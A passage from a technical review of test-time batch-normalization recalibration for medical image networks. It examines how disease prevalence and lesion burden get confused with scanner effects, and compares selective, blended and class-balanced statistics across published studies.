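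Sharma and Tapadiva found some evidence that scanner effects can be told apart from class differences. They gave all four collections the same proportions of cell types and trained a simple linear classifier to predict which collection an image came from. It was right 99.7% of the time on average, and 99.0% when the images showed only one cell type, so the instruments and laboratories leave a strong trace that doesn't depend on case mix. In the 11 models they examined, only 3% to 16% of the variation that distinguishes cell types lay along the three directions that best distinguished the collections. The scanner effects and class differences therefore mostly pointed in different directions, which is necessary for separating them using channel means. However, finding those directions required several collections, and equalizing the cell types required labels, so a hospital with one unlabeled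 batch could not repeat the measurement.

All 18 scenarios used images from a new instrument, so the study cannot isolate how much a changed mixture alone reduces performance on the original instrument, as Vianna and colleagues' appendix test does. The resampling changed how many cells of each type were in the batch but not how abnormal they looked.

### Tumours and lesions

Evidence on segmentation is harder to interpret. Using a patient's own statistics worsened the results in some studies and improved them in others, and none of the studies was designed to test whether lesions were the reason.

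In *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* (2025), Joshi, Osuala and colleagues trained a network to outline breast tumours on MRI scans from Duke University and tested it on 30 scans from each of two other American collections, TCGA-BRCA and ISPY1. Replacing the stored statistics with those of the scan being processed lowered the average Dice score from 0.625 to 0.519 on TCGA-BRCA and from 0.659 to 0.628 on ISPY1. Only adjusting the stored statistics towards those of the scan changed the scores little, to 0.642 and 0.656. The method that Joshi and colleagues propose keeps the stored statistics and trains the rest of the network on each new scan. Without the stored statistics, its score on TCGA-BRCA fell from 0.681 to 0.381.

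Joshi and colleagues' explanation is that a single image contains too little data to represent the target hospital. This is plausible, especially for the deeper layers. The network processes blocks of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels, and if it halves each dimension five times, each channel in the deepest layer has only 64 values from which to compute a mean and variance.

Lesion burden could also have contributed. At the Duke scans' median resolution, a block of that size covers about one litre. A round tumour 3 cm across would fill 1.4% of it, too little to suppress its own signal in the earlier example channel, but one 6 cm across would fill 11%. Blocks without any tumour would have the opposite problem, a lowered threshold and false lesions. The TCGA-BRCA results are consistent with false lesions. The Hausdorff distance, which measures how far the predicted outline is from the true one, rose from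 16.7 to 35.2, and false marks far from the tumour often cause such a jump. But an unrepresentative mean could also produce false marks. The paper doesn't break down scores by tumour size or by whether a block contained tumour, either of which would help to decide between the two explanations.

Experiments on multiple sclerosis found the opposite. In *UNISELF*, Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 21 brain scans of five people, all from one scanner, and tested them on several other collections, including scans of 93 people taken on nine machines. On these other collections, networks that computed new statistics for every slice did better than networks that used the stored ones, and the latter tended to miss lesion tissue.

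An MRI examination for multiple sclerosis produces several types of image, and hospitals do not all record the same ones. To prepare for this, Zhang and colleagues blanked out a random selection of image types during training. This put the stored statistics at an unusual disadvantage, because they averaged over complete and incomplete examinations and fitted none of them well. Per-slice statistics had a larger advantage when FLAIR, the most informative type, was missing. Replacing an image with zeros drastically changes a network's activations without changing the patient, so new statistics should remove this kind of difference.

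The training procedure also introduced a difference in lesion burden, because every training slice contained at least one lesion voxel, whereas a complete brain scan usually includes many slices with none. Computing statistics slice by slice, instead of using the stored ones, would lower the effective threshold on those lesion-free slices. Some of the improvement in finding lesions could therefore have come from a lower threshold rather than from better correction for the scanner. The effect is probably modest, because multiple sclerosis lesions usually occupy a small part of a slice. Their small size might also explain why a slice's own statistics did not suppress them, but this is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues did not vary lesion burden.

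*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares 20 ways of adapting segmentation networks to new hospitals. One of them, TENT, is close to recalibration, but it adjusts the scales and shifts, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, as well as recomputing the statistics, to make the network's predictions more confident.

| Structure | Dice without adaptation | Dice with TENT |
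|---|---|---|
| Lungs on chest X-rays | 0.909 | 0.933 |
| Structures in retinal photographs | 0.895 | 0.902 |
| Melanoma on skin photographs | 0.853 | 0.856 |
| Colorectal tumour tissue on slides | 0.803 | 0.789 |

Results improved for normal anatomy but barely improved or got worse for diseased tissue. Karani and colleagues found the same pattern, and it is again what we would expect if lesion burden were the cause.

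I would not put much weight on four rows, though.

Only six of the 20 methods raised the Dice score on the tumour slides, and many of the other 14 do not recompute any statistics. Yu and colleagues had also discarded slide patches with less than 1% tumour tissue, so neither collection included patches with little or no tumour. The benchmark's averages were better for brain tumours and thyroid nodules. Across the family of five methods that includes TENT, Dice rose from 0.595 to 0.640 on brain tumours and from 0.481 to 0.524 on thyroid nodules. But the other four methods in that family work differently, so these averages cannot isolate the effect of new statistics.

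### Varying lesion burden by itself

The table lists what each study changed independently of everything else.

| Study | Case mix | Scanner or image quality | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vianna and colleagues, liver ultrasound | Yes, four proportions | Yes, added speckle | No |
| Sharma and Tapadiva, blood cells | Yes, six mixtures | Three new collections, never the original instrument | Yes, 16 to 128 cells |
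| Joshi and colleagues, breast MRI | No | Two new collections | No, one scan at a time |
| Zhang and colleagues, brain MRI | No | Yes, artificial faults and missing image types | No, one slice at a time |
| Yu and colleagues, seven types of image | No | One new collection per task | No |

Both studies that varied case mix tested whole-image classification. None of the three segmentation studies varied lesion burden on a fixed scanner, so only the earlier calculations and indirect evidence support the prediction that segmentation models will miss real lesions and mark false ones.

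A group with labeled scans from one hospital could test the effect of lesion share directly, without much difficulty, by adapting Vianna and colleagues' appendix test to vary lesion share instead of prevalence. The researchers would set aside some patients for testing, then build recalibration batches from the rest with, say, 0%, 2%, 5% and 20% of voxels in lesions. Each batch would contain the same number of patients, all from the same scanner. They would freeze the statistics from each batch and run the network on the same test patients, so that any change in the outlines could come only from the batch.

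Patients with large tumours are often sicker than others and may have had treatment that changes the surrounding tissue, so their scans may differ in more than the tumour itself. Taking all the batches from the same patients would reduce this problem. Slices that pass through the tumour would form the high-burden batches, and slices just above or below it would form the low-burden ones. The results should include the share of lesions found at each lesion size and the number of false lesions on healthy scans, because a single Dice average could hide that the model misses small tumours while still finding large ones.

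## Recalibrating only some layers or channels, or only partly

Recomputing any layer's statistics at a new hospital makes them depend on the hospital's case mix as well as its scanner. Recalibrating only the layers or channels that respond weakly to disease can limit the effect of case mix, as can moving all the stored statistics only part of the way towards the new ones. Both methods work without labels from the new hospital, but they give up some of the correction for the scanner.

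### Early layers and late layers

Burns and Steinhardt expect shallow layers to respond to edges and colours, which appear in images of every class, and deep layers to respond to patterns specific to particular classes. If they are right, the difference $D$ between healthy and diseased activations is small in the early layers, and so is the error that a change in prevalence causes there. The scanner's effect, however, is already present in the input image. If that effect is a uniform gain and offset on a greyscale image, the first normalization layer cancels it, so the later layers have nothing to correct.

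To test the idea, they used a network with 37 normalization layers and the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10-C. The target images came from only some of the ten classes, but the network could still predict any of them. With only one class, recalibrating all 37 layers reduced accuracy to below 50%, but accuracy stayed high when they left the last 16 layers unchanged. Leaving the first layers unchanged did not help, so the benefit depends on which layers keep their stored statistics, not just how many. On TinyImageNet-C, a harder set of corrupted photographs, there was less difference between leaving the first layers unchanged and leaving the last ones unchanged.

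Vianna and colleagues varied how far recalibration extended into a different CIFAR-10 network, moving the stopping point one layer at a time. On clean images with some classes missing, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster as recalibration reached the late layers. On noisy images with all ten classes present, stopping somewhere between the 8th and 15th layers clearly beat the stored statistics. With classes missing, stopping there beat full recalibration and often the stored statistics too. They note that the best stopping point is not known in advance, so a hospital would need labeled images to find it.

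*LeanTTA* (Dong, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) adapted either all the normalization layers of an 18-layer network or only those in its shallow half. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 75.7% without adaptation, 78.7% with the shallow half adapted and 78.9% with all layers adapted. On corrupted ImageNet images, the corresponding figures were 34.3%, 36.1% and 37.4%, so the shallow half supplied a little over half of the gain on that dataset.

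When a hospital recalibrates every layer, each layer removes any constant shift that the previous one introduced. But if recalibration stops at layer 21, layer 22 still subtracts its old mean and doesn't remove a shift from layer 21. The last recalibrated layer therefore needs to be one that disease barely affects.

### Choosing channels by their response to each class

Channels in the same layer can respond very differently to recalibration. Vianna and colleagues listed the 10% of channels in each layer that recalibration changed most. The lists for a single-class batch and a ten-class batch overlapped more in early layers than in late ones. But the lists for two different single-class batches, such as planes and cats, could differ substantially throughout the network.

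Their selective method, Hybrid-TTN, therefore combines depth with a score for each channel:

1. Before releasing the network, the developer runs labeled source images through it one class at a time and records each channel's mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for class $c$. The channel's score for that class is $(\mu_S-\mu_c)^2+(\sigma_S-\sigma_c)^2$, where $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the stored values. This is the squared Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one bell curve would have to move and stretch to become the other.
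2. At the new hospital, the method adds up each channel's scores, giving every class equal weight.
3. In each layer, the channels with the highest totals keep their stored statistics and the rest receive new ones. The share that keeps them rises in a straight line from 0% in the first normalization layer to 100% in the last.
4. The network classifies the batch, and its predictions supply an estimate of the class proportions.
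5. The method repeats the selection with each class weighted by its estimated proportion, so that channels sensitive to the common classes are now the likeliest to keep their stored statistics. The network then classifies the batch again, and these predictions are final.

In the two-group example, the stored mean is 0 and the stored standard deviation is 2.24, while diseased images alone have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The score for disease is therefore about 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. A channel unaffected by disease has a score of 0. The hospital needs only the list of scores, so no source images have to be shared.

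Vianna and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn and tested the result on single-class CIFAR-10 batches. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with using stored statistics.

| Channels that receive new statistics | Clean images (stored: 95.0%) | Heaviest corruption (stored: 59.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | −75.1 | −42.2 |
| Random choice, same schedule by depth | −21.9 | −14.1 |
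| Low scores, classes weighted equally | −14.1 | −1.3 |
| Low scores, predicted proportions (full method) | −8.0 | +3.8 |
| Low scores, true proportions | −7.8 | +8.1 |

Even with channels picked at random, the depth schedule prevents 53 of the 75 points of loss on clean images. Choosing channels by score prevents another 8, and using the predicted proportions another 6. Using the true proportions instead would add almost nothing on clean images but 4 points on corrupted ones, where the first predictions are less accurate. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and the heaviest corruption, the network was initially right only about a quarter of the time, and the advantage of true over predicted proportions grew to between 8 and 10 points.

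When the class mix has not changed, this protection only slightly reduces the gain from recalibration. On heavily corrupted batches with all ten classes, Hybrid-TTN gained 23.1 points and full recalibration gained 25.2. With three classes, Hybrid-TTN gained 16.9 points, while full recalibration lost 3.5.

I would expect the second selection to help less with a diagnosis that has only two outcomes. If a share $\pi$ of the source images is diseased, the stored mean lies $\pi D$ from the healthy mean and $(1-\pi)D$ from the diseased mean. Giving disease a weight of $q$ makes the part of the total score that comes from the means

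$$D^2\left[(1-q)\pi^2+q(1-\pi)^2\right].$$

The bracket is the same for every channel, so a new estimate of $q$ multiplies all these scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Only differences in the standard deviations can then alter the selection.

The score also depends on a channel's arbitrary scale. Doubling a filter's weights doubles its activations. Normalization cancels the change, so the network's output stays the same, but the score quadruples. Dividing each score by the channel's stored variance would fix this.

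Hybrid-TTN allows for different class proportions but assumes that each class looks as it did at the source. A channel that responds only to very large tumours gets a low score if few source patients had them. At the cancer centre, where many patients have such tumours, the method could recalibrate that channel as if it were safe to do so.

### Diseases that change texture or brightness

There is a good case for recalibrating only the early layers when lesions are small. In the earlier example, a square lesion 20 pixels wide affected 0.18% of positions in an early layer and 5.5% in a deeper one. The case is much weaker for diffuse diseases such as fatty liver, which change the brightness or texture of a whole organ and so affect even the first layer.

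Burns and Steinhardt suggest that recalibration works as a kind of style transfer, giving the target images the texture and colouring of the source images. In their example, green is a sign of a frog, but then every photograph becomes greener. A slightly green photograph is now weak evidence of a frog, so it makes sense to subtract the extra green. The same reasoning applies to a scanner that makes every liver brighter. But if livers are brighter at the new hospital because most of the patients have fatty livers, subtracting the extra brightness removes the evidence for the diagnosis.

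A batch of healthy livers has the opposite problem if most of the training images showed fatty ones. Recalibration raises the batch's average brightness to the stored mean, so the healthy livers reach every later layer almost as bright as fatty ones did in training. Hybrid-TTN would not prevent this, because its schedule gives every first-layer channel new statistics.

Vianna and colleagues' liver images don't show whether this effect matters in practice. By this reasoning, all-healthy batches should be harmed most, yet at the second hospital the selective method gained accuracy on those batches and lost it on all-fatty ones. The new scanner also affected the images, and the benefit of correcting for it may have outweighed the error. A cleaner test would recalibrate the liver network layer by layer on images from its own hospital, but Vianna and colleagues ran the layer-by-layer test only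 on photographs.

A developer can check the premise for a particular disease without target images. Dividing the class scores from the labeled source data by each channel's variance shows how strongly the disease affects each layer. If ill and healthy patients already differ clearly in the first few layers, recalibrating only those layers offers little protection.

### Blending the old and new statistics

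Instead of choosing between the two sets of statistics, a hospital can mix them:

$$\mu=w\,\mu_{\text{new}}+(1-w)\,\mu_S,\qquad \sigma^2=w\,\sigma^2_{\text{new}}+(1-w)\,\sigma^2_S.$$

Here $w$ is the weight on the target statistics, from 0 (stored statistics only) to 1 (full recalibration). *Multi-Scale Global-Instance Prompt Tuning for Continual Test-time Adaptation in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses this blend because statistics from a few target images are unreliable and the source statistics may no longer fit.

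If unreliable estimates are the main worry, the weight should grow with the number of target images $n$. A simple choice is

$$w=\frac{n}{N+n},$$

which treats the stored statistics as if they were worth $N$ images from the new hospital. With $N=16$, one image gets a weight of 0.06, 16 images get 0.5 and 64 get 0.8. The breast-screening programme's 200 mammograms would get 0.93, so its network would suffer nearly the whole error from having no cancers in the batch. Collecting more mammograms would push the weight even closer to 1.

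To see what a blend does about case mix, let the scanner add an offset $b$ to a channel, and let the difference in patients change the channel's mean by $d$. (Assume for now that the scanner does not change the gain.) The new mean is $\mu_S+b+d$. The correct mean to subtract is $\mu_S+b$, because $d$ reflects real disease. The blend subtracts $\mu_S+w(b+d)$, which leaves an error of

$$b-w(b+d)=(1-w)\,b-w\,d.$$

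The stored statistics leave the whole scanner offset, full recalibration leaves the whole case-mix change with its sign reversed, and a blend leaves some of each. In the two-group example, a prevalence of one in eight makes $d=-1.5$. If the scanner adds 1, the error is 1 with the stored statistics and 1.5 after full recalibration, and every blend gives an error between those values. If the scanner subtracts 1 instead, the two parts cancel at a weight of 0.4. That weight is $b/(b+d)$, the scanner's share of the total change, which can't be determined from the batch statistics.

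A hospital that doesn't know $b$ and $d$ might still know how large they tend to be. Suppose they vary independently from hospital to hospital and both average zero. The product of the two errors then averages out, and the mean squared error is

$$(1-w)^2\,\mathrm{var}(b)+w^2\,\mathrm{var}(d).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $(1-w)\,\mathrm{var}(b)=w\,\mathrm{var}(d)$, so the best weight is

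$$w=\frac{\mathrm{var}(b)}{\mathrm{var}(b)+\mathrm{var}(d)}.$$

If a typical scanner offset is 1 and a typical case-mix change is 0.5, in the same units, the best weight on the new hospital's statistics is 0.8. The typical error is then 0.45, compared with 0.5 for full recalibration and 1 for the stored statistics. If both are typically 1, an equal blend is best, with a typical error of 0.71. Giving the new statistics more weight reduces the error from the scanner but increases the error from case mix, so even the best weight leaves some of both.

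This result also shows what the weight $n/(N+n)$ leaves out. The mean of $n$ images has a sampling variance of $v/n$, where $v$ is the variance between images, and this adds to $\mathrm{var}(d)$ in the formula. If case mix never changes, the best weight becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{var}(b)}{\mathrm{var}(b)+v/n}=\frac{n}{n+v/\mathrm{var}(b)},$$

which is the same rule with $N=v/\mathrm{var}(b)$. If case mix does change, the best weight stops rising at $\mathrm{var}(b)/(\mathrm{var}(b)+\mathrm{var}(d))$, however many images the hospital collects.

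In medicine, the assumption that $d$ averages zero often fails. Developers may train on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, while hardly any women in a screening programme have cancer. In the two-group example, $d$ would be about −1.98 at every such programme. The formula must then use the mean square of $d$, about 3.9, instead of its variance. With typical scanner offsets of 1, the best weight falls to 0.2 and the typical error is 0.89, hardly better than the error of 1 from using the stored statistics. Independence can also fail, for example if the hospitals that receive the sickest patients tend to buy a particular type of scanner.

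The best weight also differs between channels, since $d$ is large only in channels that respond to disease. Hybrid-TTN accounts for this crudely, using a weight of 0 for channels that respond strongly to class and 1 for the others.

For segmentation, blending the variance matters more than blending the mean. In the earlier example of a lesion channel, raising lesion burden from 2% to 20% cut the share of lesion voxels that the recalibrated network found to 32%. The network would find 80% with an equal blend and 99% with the stored statistics. If lesion burden instead stayed at 2% and a new scanner added 3 to every activation, the network would flag 68% of background voxels with the stored statistics, 15% with an equal blend and 0.55% with full recalibration.

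Some evidence suggests there are reasons besides sampling noise to keep part of the old statistics. *SPeaR* (2026) tested target weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C with batches of 4 to 256 images. An equal blend was best at every batch size on both datasets, whereas a weight chosen only to limit noise would have risen as the batches grew. The method also updates the network on the target images, and the steps between weights were coarse, so I wouldn't read much into the exact value of 0.5.

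### Averaging over several blends

*Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt* (Dong, Konz and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that adapts a network to one image at a time. InTEnt runs the image through the network six times, with target weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and averages the six maps of predicted probabilities, which avoids having to choose a single weight.

Maps with lower entropy count for more in this average. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when a pixel's predicted probability is 0 or 1, and highest at 0.5. The method calculates entropy separately for pixels marked as structure and as background, so that a large background does not hide uncertainty about a small structure. It then rescales the six results to span a range of exactly 1 and converts them to weights with an exponential function. The most confident map can therefore count for only $e$ (about 2.7)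 times as much as the least confident one.

They tested the method on spinal cord grey matter, lungs and retinal blood vessels, using 24 pairs of source and target datasets. The table shows average Dice scores, with a separate column for networks trained at each of the four spinal cord sites.

| Target weight | All ten source collections | Cord site 1 | Cord site 2 | Cord site 3 | Cord site 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
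| 0 (stored) | 0.640 | 0.490 | 0.729 | 0.340 | 0.753 |
| 0.2 | 0.686 | 0.578 | 0.724 | 0.377 | 0.773 |
| 0.4 | 0.705 | 0.616 | 0.711 | 0.416 | 0.778 |
| 0.6 | 0.712 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 0.458 | 0.764 |
| 0.8 | 0.708 | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.496 | 0.723 |
| 1 (image's own) | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.658 | 0.473 | 0.632 |
| InTEnt | 0.717 | 0.622 | 0.714 | 0.452 | 0.792 |

The best fixed weight was different for each of the four sites, from 0 at site 2 to 0.8 at site 3, although the task was the same. InTEnt narrowly beat every fixed weight on average, but at site 3 it did worse than three of them. A plain average of the six maps scored 0.714, so the entropy weights added very little. Using only the map with the lowest entropy was worse, at 0.694.

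All three tasks involve normal anatomy, which takes up a similar share of the image in most people. A large lesion would be a harder test. In the earlier example of a cropped liver slice that is 40% tumour, an average tumour voxel has an activation of 5, and the effective thresholds for the six blends range from 2.5 to 7.3. The voxel passes in three of the six blends, so it is on the borderline of an evenly weighted vote.

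The entropy weights could then favor the wrong blends. The published formula assigns zero foreground entropy to a map with no lesion pixels, so it treats a blend that erases a lesion completely as certain. InTEnt therefore depends on the image's case mix being ordinary enough that most of the six blends still show the lesion.

### Weights that vary by layer or image

LeanTTA also adapts to one image at a time, but it sets a separate weight in every layer. It begins with a fixed blend of the stored statistics and the image's own. Then it measures how far the blended means $\mu_j$ have moved from the stored means $\mu_{S,j}$ across the layer's channels, each with stored variance $\sigma_{S,j}^2$:

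$$s=1-\exp\!\Big(-\sum_j \frac{(\mu_j-\mu_{S,j})^2}{\sigma_{S,j}^2}\Big).$$

This number is 0 when nothing has changed and approaches 1 when the change is large. As it increases, more weight shifts back to the stored statistics, up to a limit, so the image's own statistics always keep some weight. After each image, the network returns to its original state.

On photographs whose type of corruption changed from one image to the next, the method raised accuracy from 76.3% to 79.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.1% to 37.1% on ImageNet. Dong, Kwon and colleagues also tested it on birdsong recordings, but not on medical images.

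The rule would offer some protection against self-suppression, because a patient with a very large tumour has unusual statistics, which would be partly discounted. It would also weaken the correction for an unusual scanner, when the hospital needs it most. Because the formula sums over all channels, $s$ easily becomes high in wide layers. If every channel moves by a tenth of its standard deviation, $s$ is 0.47 with 64 channels and 0.99 with 512. Deep layers usually have more channels, so the rule may give more weight to the stored statistics there, even though it doesn't explicitly include depth.

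Other methods set the weight differently. *DyNo* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mixes in a third set of statistics, a moving average that gradually bridges source and target, and sets the proportions from an estimate of the shift. *Skeleton-Guided Progressive Test-Time Adaptation for Thin Curvilinear Structures* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a target weight of $\sqrt n/(\sqrt n+\tau)$ for the $n$-th image, where $\tau$ is a constant. The target statistics still come from that one image, but their weight rises with $n$ because the method also trains the scales and shifts, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which gradually adapt to the new images.

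That schedule is reasonable for their retinal vessels and roads. With tumours, a patient's result would depend on how many patients were processed before them. If $\tau$ were 10, the first patient's own statistics would have a weight of 0.09 and the ten-thousandth patient's a weight of 0.91, so the same large tumour could be visible in the first scan and suppressed in the ten-thousandth.

*A3-TTA* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) blends features from different images instead. It stores target images on which the network was confident and finds the one most similar to each new image. It then mixes the two images' features at the network's narrowest layer, giving the stored image more weight the more similar it is, and normalizes the mixture with the stored image's mean and standard deviation. This raised average Dice scores by 10 points for heart structures and 18 for the prostate. In tumour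 segmentation, if the stored images came mainly from healthy patients, a patient with a tumour would receive a healthy patient's statistics.

None of these rules bases the weight on the cause of the change. Hospitals A and B in the earlier example had the same mean and variance, so a rule based on how far these statistics have shifted gives both hospitals the same weight. But the weight should be 0 at A, where only the patients differ, and 1 at B, where only the scanner differs.

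## Estimating statistics from comparable patients or tissue

Blending statistics or protecting some channels always gives up part of the scanner correction. A hospital could avoid this loss by comparing images of similar patients or tissue. Healthy livers at the source and target hospitals should produce the same activations on the same scanner, so any difference between them comes from the scanner. The same holds for two groups of similar tumours, or for one person scanned at both hospitals. However, comparable images are hard to find when the target images have no labels.

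### Giving each class its training weight

Class-balanced statistics are means and variances computed with each class given a chosen weight instead of its share in the batch. Let $\pi_c$ be the share of class $c$ in the source data, and let $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ be the mean and variance of that class's images at the target. The balanced statistics are

$$\mu=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mu_c,\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_c \pi_c\left[\sigma_c^2+(\mu_c-\mu)^2\right].$$

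If the new scanner turns every activation $x$ into $ax+b$, a class with source mean $m_c$ has mean $am_c+b$ at the target. The weights add up to 1, so the balanced mean is $a\mu_S+b$, which is the mean that recalibration should subtract. By the same argument, the balanced variance is $a^2\sigma_S^2$, so neither statistic depends on the target's prevalence.

This works only if the scanner changes every class by the same gain and offset, and if each class otherwise looks as it did at the source. The cancer centre doesn't meet the second condition because its tumours are larger than those in the training data, so its diseased images have a different mean even if every label is correct.

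The weights should be the source proportions, because the stored statistics reflect them. Published methods often weight all classes equally, which is equivalent for CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally common. Equal weights would be a mistake for the liver ultrasound network, whose training images were 84% fatty. The new mean would describe a hospital with 50% prevalence, and would be off by 1.36 in a channel whose class means differ by 4.

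### When the labels are predictions

Without labels, the hospital has to sort its images by the network's own predictions, which the new scanner has already affected. In the two-group example, a hospital with 10% prevalence might have a scanner that adds 1 to every activation. Healthy images then follow $N(-1,1)$ and diseased images follow $N(3,1)$, but the network still uses its old threshold of 0.

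Among 1,000 patients, the network classifies 243 as diseased, but 143 of these are healthy. Their images have a mean activation of 0.53, which lowers the group's mean from 3 to 1.55. The images classified as healthy average −1.29 instead of −1 because the highest healthy activations are missing from them. The hospital takes the midpoint of 1.55 and −1.29 and estimates the offset as 0.13, when it is actually 1. The table compares this estimate with others, using figures calculated from this example.

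| Method | Estimated offset | Healthy patients flagged | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored statistics | 0 | 15.9% | 143 |
| Plain recalibration | −0.6 | 34.5% | 310 |
| Balanced, predicted labels | 0.13 | 12.9% | 117 |
| Balanced, predictions repeated until stable | 0.67 | 4.8% | 44 |
| Balanced, true labels | 1 | 2.3% | 23 |

Using predicted labels avoids the harm of plain recalibration but corrects only an eighth of the offset. Repeating the procedure helps in this case, because moving the threshold to 0.13 gives slightly better labels, which give a slightly better estimate, and the threshold settles at 0.67.

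At the breast-screening programme, repetition makes the estimate worse. If its scanner also adds 1, the network flags about 32 of the 200 women, although none has cancer, and the balanced estimate is −0.38. Because the method always splits the women into two groups, each repetition moves the threshold closer to the middle of the healthy women. The estimate ends at −1, the same as with plain recalibration.

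The quality of the predictions also matters, as Sharma and Tapadiva found with blood cells. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) reports that a related step, sampling target images evenly by predicted class during training, lowered per-class accuracy by about 1% on OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. The final method omits this step.

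### Balanced batch normalization

Su, Xu and Jia (2023), in *Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation*, built class-balanced statistics into the normalization layer itself. Their layer stores a separate mean and variance for every class and updates them as images arrive:

1. The network predicts a class for each image in the batch.
2. For each image assigned to class $k$, the layer averages the difference between the image's activations and the stored mean $\mu_k$ over all positions.
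3. It adds up these differences over the images in class $k$, multiplies the sum by a small rate $\eta$, and adds the result to $\mu_k$. The variance follows a similar rule.
4. It combines the class statistics with the formulas above, using equal weights, and normalizes with the result.

When there are many classes or the predictions are poor, Su and colleagues mix this update with one that ignores class. The second update's share was 0 for CIFAR-10, 0.1 for CIFAR-100 and 0.5 for ImageNet, where the uncorrected network misclassified most of the corrupted images.

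They tested the layer on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images that arrived in runs dominated by a few classes. Only the statistics changed in this comparison. The columns give the imbalance factor, which is roughly the ratio of the most common class to the rarest, and the figures are error rates.

| Statistics | 1 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 43.5% | 42.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Running average that ignores class | 29.5% | 36.4% | 44.4% | 46.7% |
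| Balanced by predicted class | 24.7% | 30.0% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Balanced statistics kept most of their benefit as the imbalance grew, while the class-blind average lost all of its benefit. The advantage of balancing was much smaller with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. At an imbalance factor of 100, the error rate there was 39.6% with balanced statistics and 40.5% with a class-blind average.

Su and colleagues' results suggest that class-blind statistics caused more harm on common classes than on rare ones, although the paper attributes their failure to errors on rare classes. At an imbalance factor of 100, the model misclassified 43.5% of CIFAR-10 images when it used a faster-moving class-blind average. The error rate was only 32.3% when every class counted equally, so most of the errors must have fallen on the common classes. This fits the earlier geometric argument, in which the most common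 class's score drops the most.

Also training the network on its own predictions can undo the benefit. Adding that step to the balanced layer raised the class-averaged error from 26.4% to 65.9%. The error fell to 24.7% only when Su and colleagues also penalized the network for drifting from a copy with the original weights.

### Classes missing from the batch

If the network assigns no image to a class, Su and colleagues' layer leaves that class's statistics unchanged. Sharma and Tapadiva instead exclude the empty class from the average. They count a class with a single image towards the mean but not the variance. If every image falls into one class, they use the source standard deviation.

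These rules can give very different answers. Suppose the screening programme knew that all its images were healthy and started from the source statistics for each class. The healthy mean would move from −2 to −1. If the programme kept the diseased mean at 2, the average of the two would be 0.5, which corrects half of the offset. If it dropped the diseased class, the average would be −1, the same as with plain recalibration. It is better to assume that the scanner shifts the missing class as much as the one that is present. The diseased mean then moves to 3 and the average to 1, which corrects the whole offset.

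A class that is present but rare causes a milder version of the problem. Su and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.0005 times the number of classes, or 0.001 for a two-way diagnosis. At that rate, replacing half of a class's old mean takes about 690 images of that class. With five cancers per thousand women, the programme would need nearly 140,000 mammograms to collect that many images of cancer.

Another way to balance the statistics is to choose the images instead of weighting them. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) keeps a memory of 64 images. Once it is full, a new image from the most common class in memory can replace only an image of that class, and is less likely to do so as more images of that class arrive. A new image from any other class replaces a random image from the most common class. The statistics then come from the memory. *BP-TTA* (2026) also keeps a class-balanced memory,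 and uses it to rebuild each incoming batch. Both methods rely on predicted classes, so a memory that looks balanced can still contain far too many healthy images.

*NOTE* also adjusts the statistics for each image, but only by the amount that they differ from the stored ones beyond a set tolerance. For the mean, the tolerance is four standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of positions. In a 56 × 56 channel, that is only 0.07 standard deviations, because the formula treats neighbouring positions as independent. A large tumour easily exceeds it. In the earlier example of a liver slice that is 40% tumour, this rule would raise the share of tumour voxels found from 1.1% to 1.6%. (Gong and colleagues train their networks with this layer in place, which might help.)

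Class-balanced statistics may also be useful for comparing hospitals. *pFedBBN* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) adapts a network at several sites without sharing images, and each site borrows most from the sites whose balanced statistics resemble its own. If the network's predictions are good, two hospitals with the same scanner will have similar balanced statistics even when their prevalences differ. Iftee and colleagues tested the method on corrupted photographs, not medical images.

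*Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead deals with class proportions near the network's output. It estimates the proportions from a running average of the predictions and feeds them to a small additional network, which adjusts the final classifier. This method also relies on predictions that the scanner may have distorted. In the two-group example with an offset of 1, using the old threshold would give an estimated prevalence of 24% when the true prevalence is 10%.

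### Matching healthy patients with healthy patients

The rule that worked for the missing class does not need the diseased images at all. Before releasing the network, the developer runs the healthy source images through it and records each channel's mean $h_S$ and standard deviation $s_S$, alongside the usual statistics for all images. The new hospital computes the same quantities, $h_T$ and $s_T$, from its own healthy images. The scanner's gain is then $a=s_T/s_S$, and the full statistics for the new scanner are

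$$\mu=h_T+a\,(\mu_S-h_S),\qquad \sigma=a\,\sigma_S.$$

The hospital corrects each layer before measuring the next, so the deeper layers receive corrected input. The source hospital doesn't have to share its images.

An all-healthy batch is the worst case for plain recalibration but the best case for this method. With an offset of 1, the programme's 200 mammograms have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, compared with −2 and 1 for healthy women at the source. The formula gives a new mean of $-1+1\times(0+2)=1$, which is the correct value. Chance variation among the 200 women adds a typical error of 0.07.

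The images can include a few from women with disease. At five cancers per thousand, the mean of an unselected screening batch is only 0.02 above that of healthy women. The programme could reduce this difference by waiting for the next screening round and keeping only images from women who were clear both times.

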